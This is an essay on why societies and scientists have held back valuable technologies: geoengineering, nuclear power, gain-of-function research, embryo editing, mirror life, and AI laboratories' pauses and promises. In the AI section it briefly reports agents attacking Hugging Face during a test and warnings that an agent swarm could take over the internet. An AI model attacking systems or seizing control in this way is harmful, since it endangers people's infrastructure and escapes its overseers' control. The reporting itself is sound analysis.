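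Outdoor experiments were more controversial. British researchers planned to spray water from a balloon, but cancelled the test in 2012 after protests and a dispute over a patent application. Harvard researchers wanted to release a small amount of mineral dust, starting with a flight in Sweden that would only test the equipment. The Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in northern Europe, objected that the technology could have catastrophic consequences. The project's advisory committee recommended cancelling the flight, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024, according to TechYes' *Harvard solar geoengineering policy analysis science*.

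The remaining case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease. In an ordinary trial, researchers have to wait for enough participants to catch the disease by chance. Ethics committees have approved challenge trials for diseases such as malaria and cholera. About 38,000 people offered to take part in challenge trials for COVID-19, but the first volunteers did not receive the virus until 2021, after regulators had authorised several vaccines.

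Heninger estimates that challenge trials could have made vaccines available two months earlier. He starts from an estimate that the pandemic cost the United States $10–22 trillion and killed 1.1–1.4 million people there, and spreads these losses evenly over 25 months. Two months of losses come to $0.8–1.8 trillion and about 100,000 lives. When he instead compares deaths in the years before and after vaccines arrived, he gets only about 20,000 lives.

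Even two months may be an overestimate, because Heninger assumes that preparations could have been complete by July 2020. By the figures he cites, it takes at least eight months to prepare a challenge trial, including finding a safe dose of the virus. Researchers who started in March 2020 would have been ready to begin that November, when Pfizer published the results of its ordinary trial. To save any time, they would have had to prepare much faster or skip steps that protected the volunteers.

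### How the restraint took hold

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* identifies social norms as one common cause, especially when rules back them up. For example, a drug company that defied its regulator by infecting volunteers to test a vaccine could have lost doctors' trust as well as the vaccine's approval. Norms can also differ greatly between neighbouring countries, as they do between France and Italy on nuclear power.

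Memorable accidents are another possible cause. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl. In 2011, soon after Fukushima, 94% of Italian voters rejected a plan for new reactors, and Germany decided to close its existing ones. But France kept its reactors after both accidents, and American construction costs had begun to rise about a decade before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Campaigners may also cite famous accidents because doing so is persuasive, even if the opposition began for other reasons. AI Impacts could not separate the two effects.

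Regulators also get more blame for harm they allow than for benefits they delay. Suppose a trial has a 1% chance of killing a volunteer and a 50% chance of saving 10,000 other people. An ethics committee that will face a scandal if the volunteer dies, but no criticism if the 10,000 die, has an incentive to refuse. Regulators have this incentive only if people can trace a victim back to their decision. Nobody could point to a particular child whom the 1926 committee on leaded petrol had harmed, which may be one reason the incentive had so little effect there.

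Finally, restraint can make a technology worse by keeping people from learning to build it. Costs often fall by a roughly constant share each time total production doubles. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, three doublings cut it by almost half. AI Impacts argues that nuclear power followed this pattern until about 1970, when opposition and regulation slowed construction and the learning that came with it. High costs then discouraged new plants even where nobody was protesting.

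Recent projects fit this explanation. Alvarez & Marsal's *The New Nuclear Delivery Model* (2026) reports that two reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, the first new ones in the United States for decades, cost nearly $35 billion instead of $14 billion and were about seven years late. The estimate for Britain's Hinkley Point C has roughly doubled to £35 billion in 2015 prices, after more than 7,000 design changes. France also had long delays at its Flamanville reactor, which it began after years without starting a new one. This suggests that a gap in building can raise costs even in a country that strongly supports nuclear power. Geoengineering has a similar problem. Opponents reject experiments because nobody has shown that it is safe, but that is hard to show without experiments.

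### Whether anybody was tempted

The biggest doubt about these cases, as AI Impacts acknowledges, is that a technology may be worth trillions of dollars to the world but very little to anyone who could use it. The table compares these two values using AI Impacts' estimates, except for the gain to an Italian voter, which is its estimate for Italy divided by the country's population.

| Technology | Estimated benefit to society | Who could have gone ahead | What they might have gained |
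|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | A large country | About $10 billion a year |
| Geoengineering | Same | A coastal city | No more than from building sea walls |
| Geoengineering | Same | An oil company | Little or nothing |
| Nuclear power in Italy | €1.8 billion a year | Voters | About €30 a year each |
| COVID-19 challenge trials | Trillions of dollars | A vaccine maker | Billions of dollars, or much less |

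On these figures, a large country would capture between 0.1% and 1% of the benefit of geoengineering, which is probably an underestimate. If global warming does trillions of dollars of damage, a country that captured a tenth of the benefit would gain $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, far more than geoengineering would cost. But it would risk being blamed for every drought or flood that followed, and perhaps sanctions or an attack by a country that disliked the results, so self-interest alone could explain its restraint.

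AI Impacts has published conflicting views on whether vaccine makers could have earned more by selling earlier. Its case study estimates that Pfizer or Moderna could have earned billions more by selling two months earlier, but its summary of all three cases calls this doubtful because demand for vaccines was not changing that quickly. A company whose factories are already at full capacity can't sell many more doses just because a trial ends sooner. Governments had also ordered hundreds of millions of doses in advance.

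An American power company deciding whether to build a reactor had to count the cost of obeying the safety rules, and nobody would have paid it for the lives saved by cleaner air, so it probably wasn't tempted to build at all. Voters and regulators held the technology back, and most voters had only a small personal stake. Italy's rejection of nuclear power is therefore good evidence that a country can refuse a useful technology for decades, but weak evidence that people will refuse one that would make them rich.

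CFCs pass this test better. Their makers already had factories and customers, and kept the profits. They stopped only when governments forced them to, but governments did so despite years of lobbying. Most of the industry survived by selling other products.

### Restraint that did harm

A country can show restraint without foresight, and some of these decisions look unwise. Jarvis and colleagues estimate that Germany's nuclear closures did many times more harm than good. Coal smoke kills people every day without making the news, while reactor accidents are rare and dramatic. Germans who feared reactors more than coal were thinking about the future, but they probably misjudged which danger was greater.

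Ethics committees are harder to judge. They may have led to more deaths in the pandemic, but the United States set up its system in 1974 after a series of scandals. In one, researchers had given hepatitis to mentally disabled children at the Willowbrook School in New York. A fair assessment would have to include the abuses the committees have prevented since then, and nobody knows how many that is.

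The harm from holding back geoengineering is the most uncertain. Heninger considers its risks much smaller than those of unchecked climate change, but the 2022 ozone assessment warned that adding particles to the stratosphere could deepen the Antarctic ozone hole and delay its recovery. Keith, a physicist who helped lead the Harvard project, argued that refusing to study the technology could increase the risk of its misuse, since a government might use it in an emergency without knowing its effects (Keith 2019).

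### Nuclear power and geoengineering since 2025

Restraint has recently weakened in both fields, partly because some companies now expect to capture more of the benefit. Technology companies want reliable electricity for data centres and have become major backers of nuclear power in the United States. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the nuclear regulator to decide on licence applications within 18 months and to reconsider its radiation limits. He also set a goal of ten large reactors under construction by 2030.

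*Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) criticises loosening nuclear safety rules to serve AI. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) warns that public opposition could obstruct new plants if local communities bear the risks but get few of the benefits.

Other countries have also changed course. In 2025 Belgium repealed its law to phase out nuclear power, Italy's government approved a draft law to allow it again, and the World Bank ended its ban on financing reactors. Britain approved two more large reactors at Sizewell, and the Canadian province of Ontario approved a small one. But Taiwan closed its last operating reactor in May 2025. China had the most reactors under construction that year, around 30. Western countries have yet to show that they can build reactors on time, and changing policy doesn't restore the experience they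 lost.

Two geoengineering start-ups are seeking a profit in different ways. Make Sunsets releases balloons filled with sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" to people who want to offset their emissions. The amounts are far too small to affect the climate, but after the company released balloons in Mexico, the government said in 2023 that it would ban such experiments. Stardust, an American-Israeli company, is developing its own reflective particle and hopes to sell its technology to governments. It raised $60 million from investors in 2025.

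Public funding has increased too. In 2025, a British government agency announced about £57 million for research, including possible small outdoor experiments. Chalmin (2026), in *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, reports that funding for high-altitude research is growing massively, although she writes for a group that opposes the technology. CleanTechnica (June 2026) quoted scientists who feared uncoordinated releases of various substances "with no governance framework".

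Some American states have instead banned geoengineering. Tennessee did so in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Florida's law allows fines of up to $100,000 and prison sentences. Many supporters of these bans believe that aircraft are already secretly spraying chemicals on the public, although there is no evidence of this. The bans can still stop experiments, but only within each state's borders. A company could release particles elsewhere, and winds would carry them around the world.

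## Research that scientists paused or gave up

Harvard's geoengineering project ended without releasing any particles. Research is easier to stop at that stage because nobody has built a factory and no customers or generals depend on the product. David Collingridge described the drawback in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is still easy to change, people know too little about its effects to say how they should change it. By the time they know enough, change has become slow and expensive. Biologists have faced this problem repeatedly since the 1970s, and some have given up work that could have made their careers.

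### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and another biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned him to object. Berg talked to colleagues and put the experiment off. By 1973 other researchers had made it much easier to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species, so one scientist's restraint was no longer enough to prevent such experiments.

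In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. Several of the signatories were leaders in the field, so they were halting their own work as well as asking their rivals to stop.

The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 around 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could restart with precautions matched to the estimated risk, but kept a few experiments off limits. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without new restrictions. Lawyers at the meeting warned the scientists that they could be liable if someone fell ill, which probably made precautions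 more appealing. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on the Asilomar recommendations.

No breach of the moratorium is known, although nobody was inspecting laboratories. The guidelines, however, were broken in early 1977, when a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing others to copy the insulin gene, used material that the NIH had not yet approved. The researchers said they had destroyed the results and started again, but the public didn't hear about the breach until months later.

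Recombinant DNA research could make a lot of money. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and the patents eventually earned Stanford and the University of California about $255 million. But the researchers gave up only months of work, not the whole field. Berg shared a Nobel Prize in 1980, partly for his work on recombinant DNA, so waiting evidently did him little harm.

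### The dispute over Asilomar

The organisers of Asilomar deliberately kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was building up its secret biological weapons programme. Historians such as Susan Wright and Sheldon Krimsky have argued that the organisers reduced a broad social question to one of laboratory safety, which scientists could claim they were best qualified to answer. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium.

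Critics also think the guidelines protected research from outside control. The guidelines were mandatory only for institutions that took NIH money, and companies merely promised to follow them. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978, but scientists lobbied against them and none passed.

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied it. The panel recommended allowing it with some extra safeguards, which suggests that the scientists had less to fear from public involvement than they thought.

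Defenders of Asilomar reply that researchers followed the guidelines, with few known exceptions, and that the NIH relaxed them in steps from 1978 as evidence came in. Tests found that the weakened bacteria used in most of the work survived poorly outside the laboratory, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only basic precautions. Starting with strict rules and relaxing them later is a sensible way to deal with the problem Collingridge described, because strict rules disrupt research least when a field is young, and regulators can drop them if the danger turns out to be small.

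Recombinant DNA has caused no known epidemic in fifty years. That record can't show whether the precautions prevented accidents or were never necessary, and it doesn't resolve the complaints about who made the decision. The moratorium was short, but that was not a failure by its own standards, because the signatories wanted time to assess the risks and never proposed giving up the technology.

The guidelines are still in force, but the NIH now wants to replace them. In August 2026 it published a draft policy (*Request for Comment*, 2026) that would extend oversight to all biohazards while reducing paperwork for low-risk work. The policy would also cover privately funded research at any institution that receives NIH money, but it would still leave out companies that receive none.

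### Viruses made more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new properties. The controversial work makes a virus or bacterium more harmful or easier to spread, usually hoping to learn which natural strains are dangerous. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on altering H5N1 bird flu to infect mammals more easily. The journals asked a US government advisory board to review them. Scientists had no precedent for withholding the results of an approved, publicly funded project at that stage, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. The board first recommended leaving out key details, then supported publishing revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012.

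In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause. It covered any work likely to make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals, as well as experiments with viruses already known to spread more easily between ferrets, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In a letter a year later, the researchers wrote that they had wanted time to explain the benefits of their work and their safety measures, and to let governments review their policies (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013), *Transmission studies resume for avian flu*).

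The pause lasted a year instead of 60 days. In January 2013 the researchers ended it, writing that its aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others", as quoted in CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends*. Laboratories that depended on US funding still had to wait for the government to finish its rules. The radio station WFDD reported that Fouchier had other funding and expected to restart within weeks.

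The pause seems to have been a small sacrifice, since the two teams already had their main results when it began and it was partly meant to win support for continuing the work. But it did delay follow-up work for six times as long as planned, and nobody reported a breach.

The US government imposed the next halt in 2014. After accidents with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 in its own laboratories, the Obama administration stopped funding experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more easily spread through the air, in mammals. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis that the NIH commissioned during the pause, notes that the government wanted to use the time to study risks and benefits. The pause initially affected 21 projects, but the NIH later let ten continue. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced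 a system for reviewing proposals one by one. By 2019 both Kawaoka and Fouchier had permission to resume.

People still disagree about whether anyone broke the 2014 pause. In 2016 the NIH decided that the pause did not cover a bat coronavirus project that the US group EcoHealth Alliance ran with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Critics, including the molecular biologist Richard Ebright, say the project was exactly the kind of work the government had meant to stop. A halt on "dangerous" research depends on predicting what an experiment will produce, so it is harder to check than a ban on, say, owning a particular virus.

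### The American funding ban of 2026

On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research. The order defined this research more broadly than in 2014. Two days later the NIH stopped accepting applications for it (NIH's *Implementation Update*), and in June the NIH told researchers that it would suspend existing projects, or end its support for those in certain foreign countries. Among people who wanted tighter control, Ebright called the order a "major step", but others were disappointed that it didn't ban the funding at once (Reason, 2025).

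The permanent policy was due in September 2025 and came out on 28 July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work on biological agents if the work is likely to have one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, helping it spread, making it resist treatment and bringing back an extinct one. An independent board will review borderline projects. Researchers must declare in writing whether their work might meet the policy's definition, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations. An institution can lose its funding over a false declaration and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

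The policy can't stop privately funded research, and it says that doing so would require a new law. But institutions that take federal money will have to report such work every year.

Scientists object mostly to the ban's breadth. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology as saying the ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute, reports that the government had suspended 40 projects in 2025 and that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In the same article, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, says the policy could turn out too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert, thought the policy was meant to discourage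 all research into infectious disease.

Suspended projects will stay paused until the NIH sets its own requirements (NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)). The policy gave agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance, and universities until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. The US government funds so much of the world's biology that it can clearly halt a type of research if it wants to. It is less clear that it has halted the right research, and a researcher whose harmless tuberculosis project lost its funding has not shown restraint.

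### Gene-edited babies

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that later generations inherit the change. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed on the proposed use. They did not oppose laboratory research. That month, Congress forbade the US drug regulator to consider any application to start such a pregnancy, and it has renewed the rule every year since.

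The norm lasted less than three years. In November 2018 news broke that He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, had edited embryos and that twin girls had been born from them (Distillations' *The CRISPR Babies* (2025)). He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, although doctors already had safe ways to keep a father from infecting his children. A third child was born in 2019. Chinese investigators said he had raised the money himself and avoided supervision. Several American scientists had known about his plans, and some had advised against them, but none raised the alarm publicly.

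The reaction was unusually harsh. He lost his university post, no journal published the experiment, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years for what *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos* calls "illegal medical practices". In March 2019 a group of 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called on governments to adopt a moratorium of perhaps five years. Governments never agreed on one, but a survey published in 2020 found that 75 countries already prohibited heritable editing and none expressly allowed it.

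The three children from He's experiment remain the only confirmed births from edited embryos. One person could break the norm, as one greedy player could empty the shared pool in Hauser and colleagues' game, but the norm, unlike the pool, survived. The punishment He received made the risks plainer to anyone thinking of copying him. Demand for embryo editing is also smaller than it might seem, because most families who carry a serious inherited disease can already avoid passing it on by testing embryos and choosing a healthy one.

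Private investors have started to test the norm again. By mid-2025 the Californian startup Bootstrap Bio was raising money to edit embryos (Bloomberg, *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push*, 2025). Another, Preventive, raised about $30 million. In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced a third, telling NPR (2025) that she wanted to do the work "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". Undark (2026) reports that her company, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 because of what she called "co-founder conflict", and that she started Origin Genomics in its place.

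Origin Genomics promised at its launch to work only in the United States and under an independent ethics board. But *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, reports that Tie hopes to get around the federal ban with state "Right to Try" laws. These laws give patients access to unapproved treatments. In September 2026 the company was still testing its technique on cells (Stein 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*).

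The headline of Tie's interview with The Guardian is "There is no way to stop this" (Kleeman (2026), in *‘There is no way to stop this’*). People who are raising money for a technology have a reason to call it inevitable, since investors like to hear it and it makes opposition look pointless. Regulators have so far stopped the technology in the United States for more than a decade. But these companies don't depend on the NIH, and they could try a country with weaker rules.

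### Human cloning

Reproductive cloning is the older and more complete case of restraint with human embryos. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Within weeks President Clinton banned federal funding for cloning people and asked private researchers to hold off. Dozens of countries later outlawed the practice, and the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005. The United States still has no federal law against cloning people.

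A company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 that it had produced a cloned baby, but never offered proof. No one has confirmed a human clone since, although Chinese scientists reported in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, and companies will clone a pet dog for tens of thousands of dollars.

Refraining from human cloning required little sacrifice. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and a doctor whose work led to hundreds of failed pregnancies or sick infants would have faced ruin. Few people want a clone badly enough to accept those risks. Still, a few rich customers could have paid for an attempt, and the lack of a confirmed case in nearly thirty years is hard to reconcile with the claim that someone will always do whatever is possible and profitable.

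### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which no one has made, would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss it. The natural enemies of bacteria might miss it too, so it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

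A letter in *Science* warned in 1992 that mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life, according to James Smith, who leads a fund for discussing the risks and cited the letter at a workshop of the US National Academies (Smith 2025, *Opening remarks*). Yet when about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in February 2019 to suggest exciting projects for the National Science Foundation, they chose mirror bacteria as a strong candidate (*No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). One attraction was that such bacteria might cheaply produce mirror-image drugs, which tend to last longer in the body.

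The synthetic biologists lost enthusiasm for making mirror bacteria when they discussed the idea with scientists in other fields, according to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*. In December 2024, an international group of 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. They argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria, or fund attempts to create them, unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. Some of them, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had worked towards mirror life and stopped. The group believes that no one is now trying to make mirror bacteria (The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*).

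The scientists gave up less than it might seem. They still support making individual mirror molecules, which hold most of the medical promise and which chemists can make without a living mirror cell. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* says such a cell is more than ten years away and would cost a great deal. But Adamala and her colleagues abandoned an ambitious goal that funders liked, and they did so before any accident or public protest.

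Governments have begun to act on the warning. The National Academies' workshop summary *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) sets out the concerns, and a US policy of July 2026 bans federal funding for creating mirror organisms. According to Huxiu, no government has yet outlawed the work by statute, and scientists disagree about whether a ban is premature. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests starting with a code of conduct and promises from scientists and funders, which could lead to regulation of the technologies that would make mirror bacteria possible. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) calls for the United States to begin work on laws and treaties alongside these voluntary steps, because laws and treaties take so long.

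Mirror life was still hypothetical in November 2026, when Nield reported in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (2026) that scientists may now have a way to detect it. Detection could help reveal a release, but by then it might be too late. BBC Science Focus reports that the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life "is growing", partly because other biologists are learning to build ordinary cells from scratch.

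### Whether stopping early is easier

The table compares the cases at the time of each halt. The entries on laboratories and money are rough judgements unless they include a figure.

| Case | Laboratories involved | Money at stake | Distance from use | Who controlled funding and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Few, with many about to start | Hundreds of millions of dollars from patents alone | Eight years to the first drug | Mostly public funders |
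| Bird flu, 2012 | A few dozen at most | Mainly grants | Main results already obtained | Mostly public funders; two journals held the key papers |
| Gain-of-function, 2014 and 2025 | 21 projects, then 40 | Mainly grants | Uncertain | US government, but only for its own money |
| Heritable editing, 2015 | Many laboratories and fertility clinics | Potentially a large fertility market | Three years to the first births | Often private investors; journals could refuse papers |
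| Mirror life, 2024 | Probably none still trying | Little so far | More than ten years | Mostly public funders |

Of the five cases, heritable editing was the closest to use in people and the only one where somebody openly defied the halt. Nobody appears to be pursuing mirror life, which is the furthest from use. This fits the idea that restraint is easier when a technology is further from use. But heritable editing also involved more people who could break the norm and more private money, and five cases are too few to separate these causes.

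The moratorium on recombinant DNA research held even though a lot of money was at stake, the technique was easy and rivals were close behind. It probably held because it was short and researchers expected to resume. Halts on research that is still far from use have to last much longer, which gives laboratories more time to break them. If every capable laboratory has a 1% chance each year of breaking a halt, there is about a 25% chance that at least one of 50 laboratories will break a seven-month halt. With only 5 laboratories and a ten-year halt, the chance is about 39%.

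The evidence therefore gives the view some support, mainly because scientists who stop early have less to lose. This also makes their restraint a weaker test of whether people will turn down a large gain. Early restraint also depends heavily on a few public funders, who can end most of a field by refusing to pay for it. If building cells from scratch becomes routine, more laboratories will be able to attempt mirror life, and some won't need public money.

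## Restraint and its absence in AI

AI is well past the stage at which biologists gave up mirror bacteria. Private companies pay for most of the leading research and already sell the results. In September 2026 Anthropic set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion in a leaked prospectus and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Few people in the earlier cases had as much to gain, or said as plainly that their own product might be disastrous.

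### Promises that gave way

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no laboratory paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Elon Musk signed the letter and launched his own AI company the same year.

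According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the length of the tasks that models can reliably complete alone used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) defends the decision not to pause in 2023. He thought the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones, and compared trying to do so to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His company, Anthropic, had just begun selling such models, so he had a stake in this conclusion. A pause could also have given people time for work that didn't depend on the models, such as writing laws or designing ways to check that a halt was being observed. Anthropic now says comparable systems for checking missiles took decades to build.

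Companies' own promises are a fairer test of restraint than a letter from outsiders, because the companies chose the terms. Three companies later changed the text of their promises.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later version | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2018: no AI for weapons, or for other technologies mainly meant to injure people | 2025: no list of forbidden uses, but human oversight and respect for international law | 6 years 8 months |
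| Anthropic | 2023: pause training if safety measures fall behind | 2026: non-binding public goals and a promise of openness about risks | 2 years 5 months |
| OpenAI | 2023: release no model whose risk is above "medium" after safeguards | 2025: may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar safeguards | 1 year 4 months |

All three companies cited competition. This fits the claim that rivalry forces even patient actors to go ahead, but a company that only wanted the money would probably have given the same explanation. The changes do show that a promise is weak evidence of restraint until a company has kept it at a real disadvantage to itself.

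### Military use

Google made its promise after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The company let its Maven contract lapse. It also stopped bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so it may have been unlikely to win anyway.

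Other companies carried on with Maven. Newsweek reported that the system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the 2026 war with Iran. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Musk's xAI.

In February 2026 Anthropic risked its Pentagon contract by refusing to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with defence contractors. Within a day, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

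Anthropic's refusal helped its reputation with some customers and employees, but short-term profit seems an unlikely motive. Rapid military adoption doesn't prove that governments are impatient either, since they may be adopting AI because they fear falling behind over decades. In both Google's case and Anthropic's, the Pentagon could turn to another supplier.

### A model and some findings held back

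In April 2026 Anthropic declined to put a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks. On 9 June the company put a similar model, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

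Anthropic therefore gave up about two months of general sales but continued to use Mythos Preview internally. In a March survey of 130 of its research staff, the typical respondent estimated that the model let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Keeping a model from customers protects them from hackers, but it doesn't slow the race if the developer uses the same model to build the next one.

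Self-interest could explain much of this decision. A wave of break-ins using the model would have brought lawsuits and regulation, and announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell is good publicity. Still, a company that cared only about the current quarter's profits would probably have sold it.

The most recent case concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research after the companies told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

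The companies are giving up some scientific credit for a period they haven't specified. They also depend on encryption and have good reason to avoid a fight with the agency, so their restraint requires little altruism. It is more like the two journals' decision to hold back papers on bird flu than a moratorium, because the research can continue.

### Calls to slow down

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, described Anthropic as urging a global pause in June. Anthropic's own text is more guarded. The company worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its successor without human help, and wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause. If there were a way to verify that other leading developers had stopped, it wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause". No such verification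 system exists, so the statement did not commit Anthropic to any immediate action.

The next month 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but they did not ask for a halt either.

Company leaders went further after an incident that summer. During a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. In an essay on 12 September, Amodei called for slower progress and wrote that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all broadly endorsed the essay within nine hours.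 Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. But by the end of the month OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

Sceptics saw a selfish motive. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know it was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to control.

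His challenge is a good test because a company that slows down alone loses some of its lead, whereas a slowdown that binds everyone keeps the leader in front. Anthropic partly met it on 30 November. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law that would limit how quickly companies use new models to improve later ones. Anthropic would begin by voluntarily waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, adds that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. Investors evidently didn't expect the delay to cost the company much.

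In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers the offer hopelessly small. He supposes that there might be six more generations of models between the start of recursive self-improvement and dangerous levels of ability. On that assumption, 14-day waits would add at most 84 days in total, while the proposed law would add 12 to 18 months. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and of the two measures, only the law might add that much time. Even these totals overstate the delay, because researchers can keep using older models during each wait.

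Amodei also wrote in November that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", although he would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June that it would expect to pause if its rivals verifiably did. He may have doubted that verification would come in time, but he also considered a pause undesirable because he worried about authoritarian states building powerful AI first and about losing the technology's benefits.

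### Why rivals can't simply agree

American competition law gives companies a further reason to act alone. The Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade, and courts usually condemn a deal between competitors to limit output, regardless of its purpose. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding endangered public safety.

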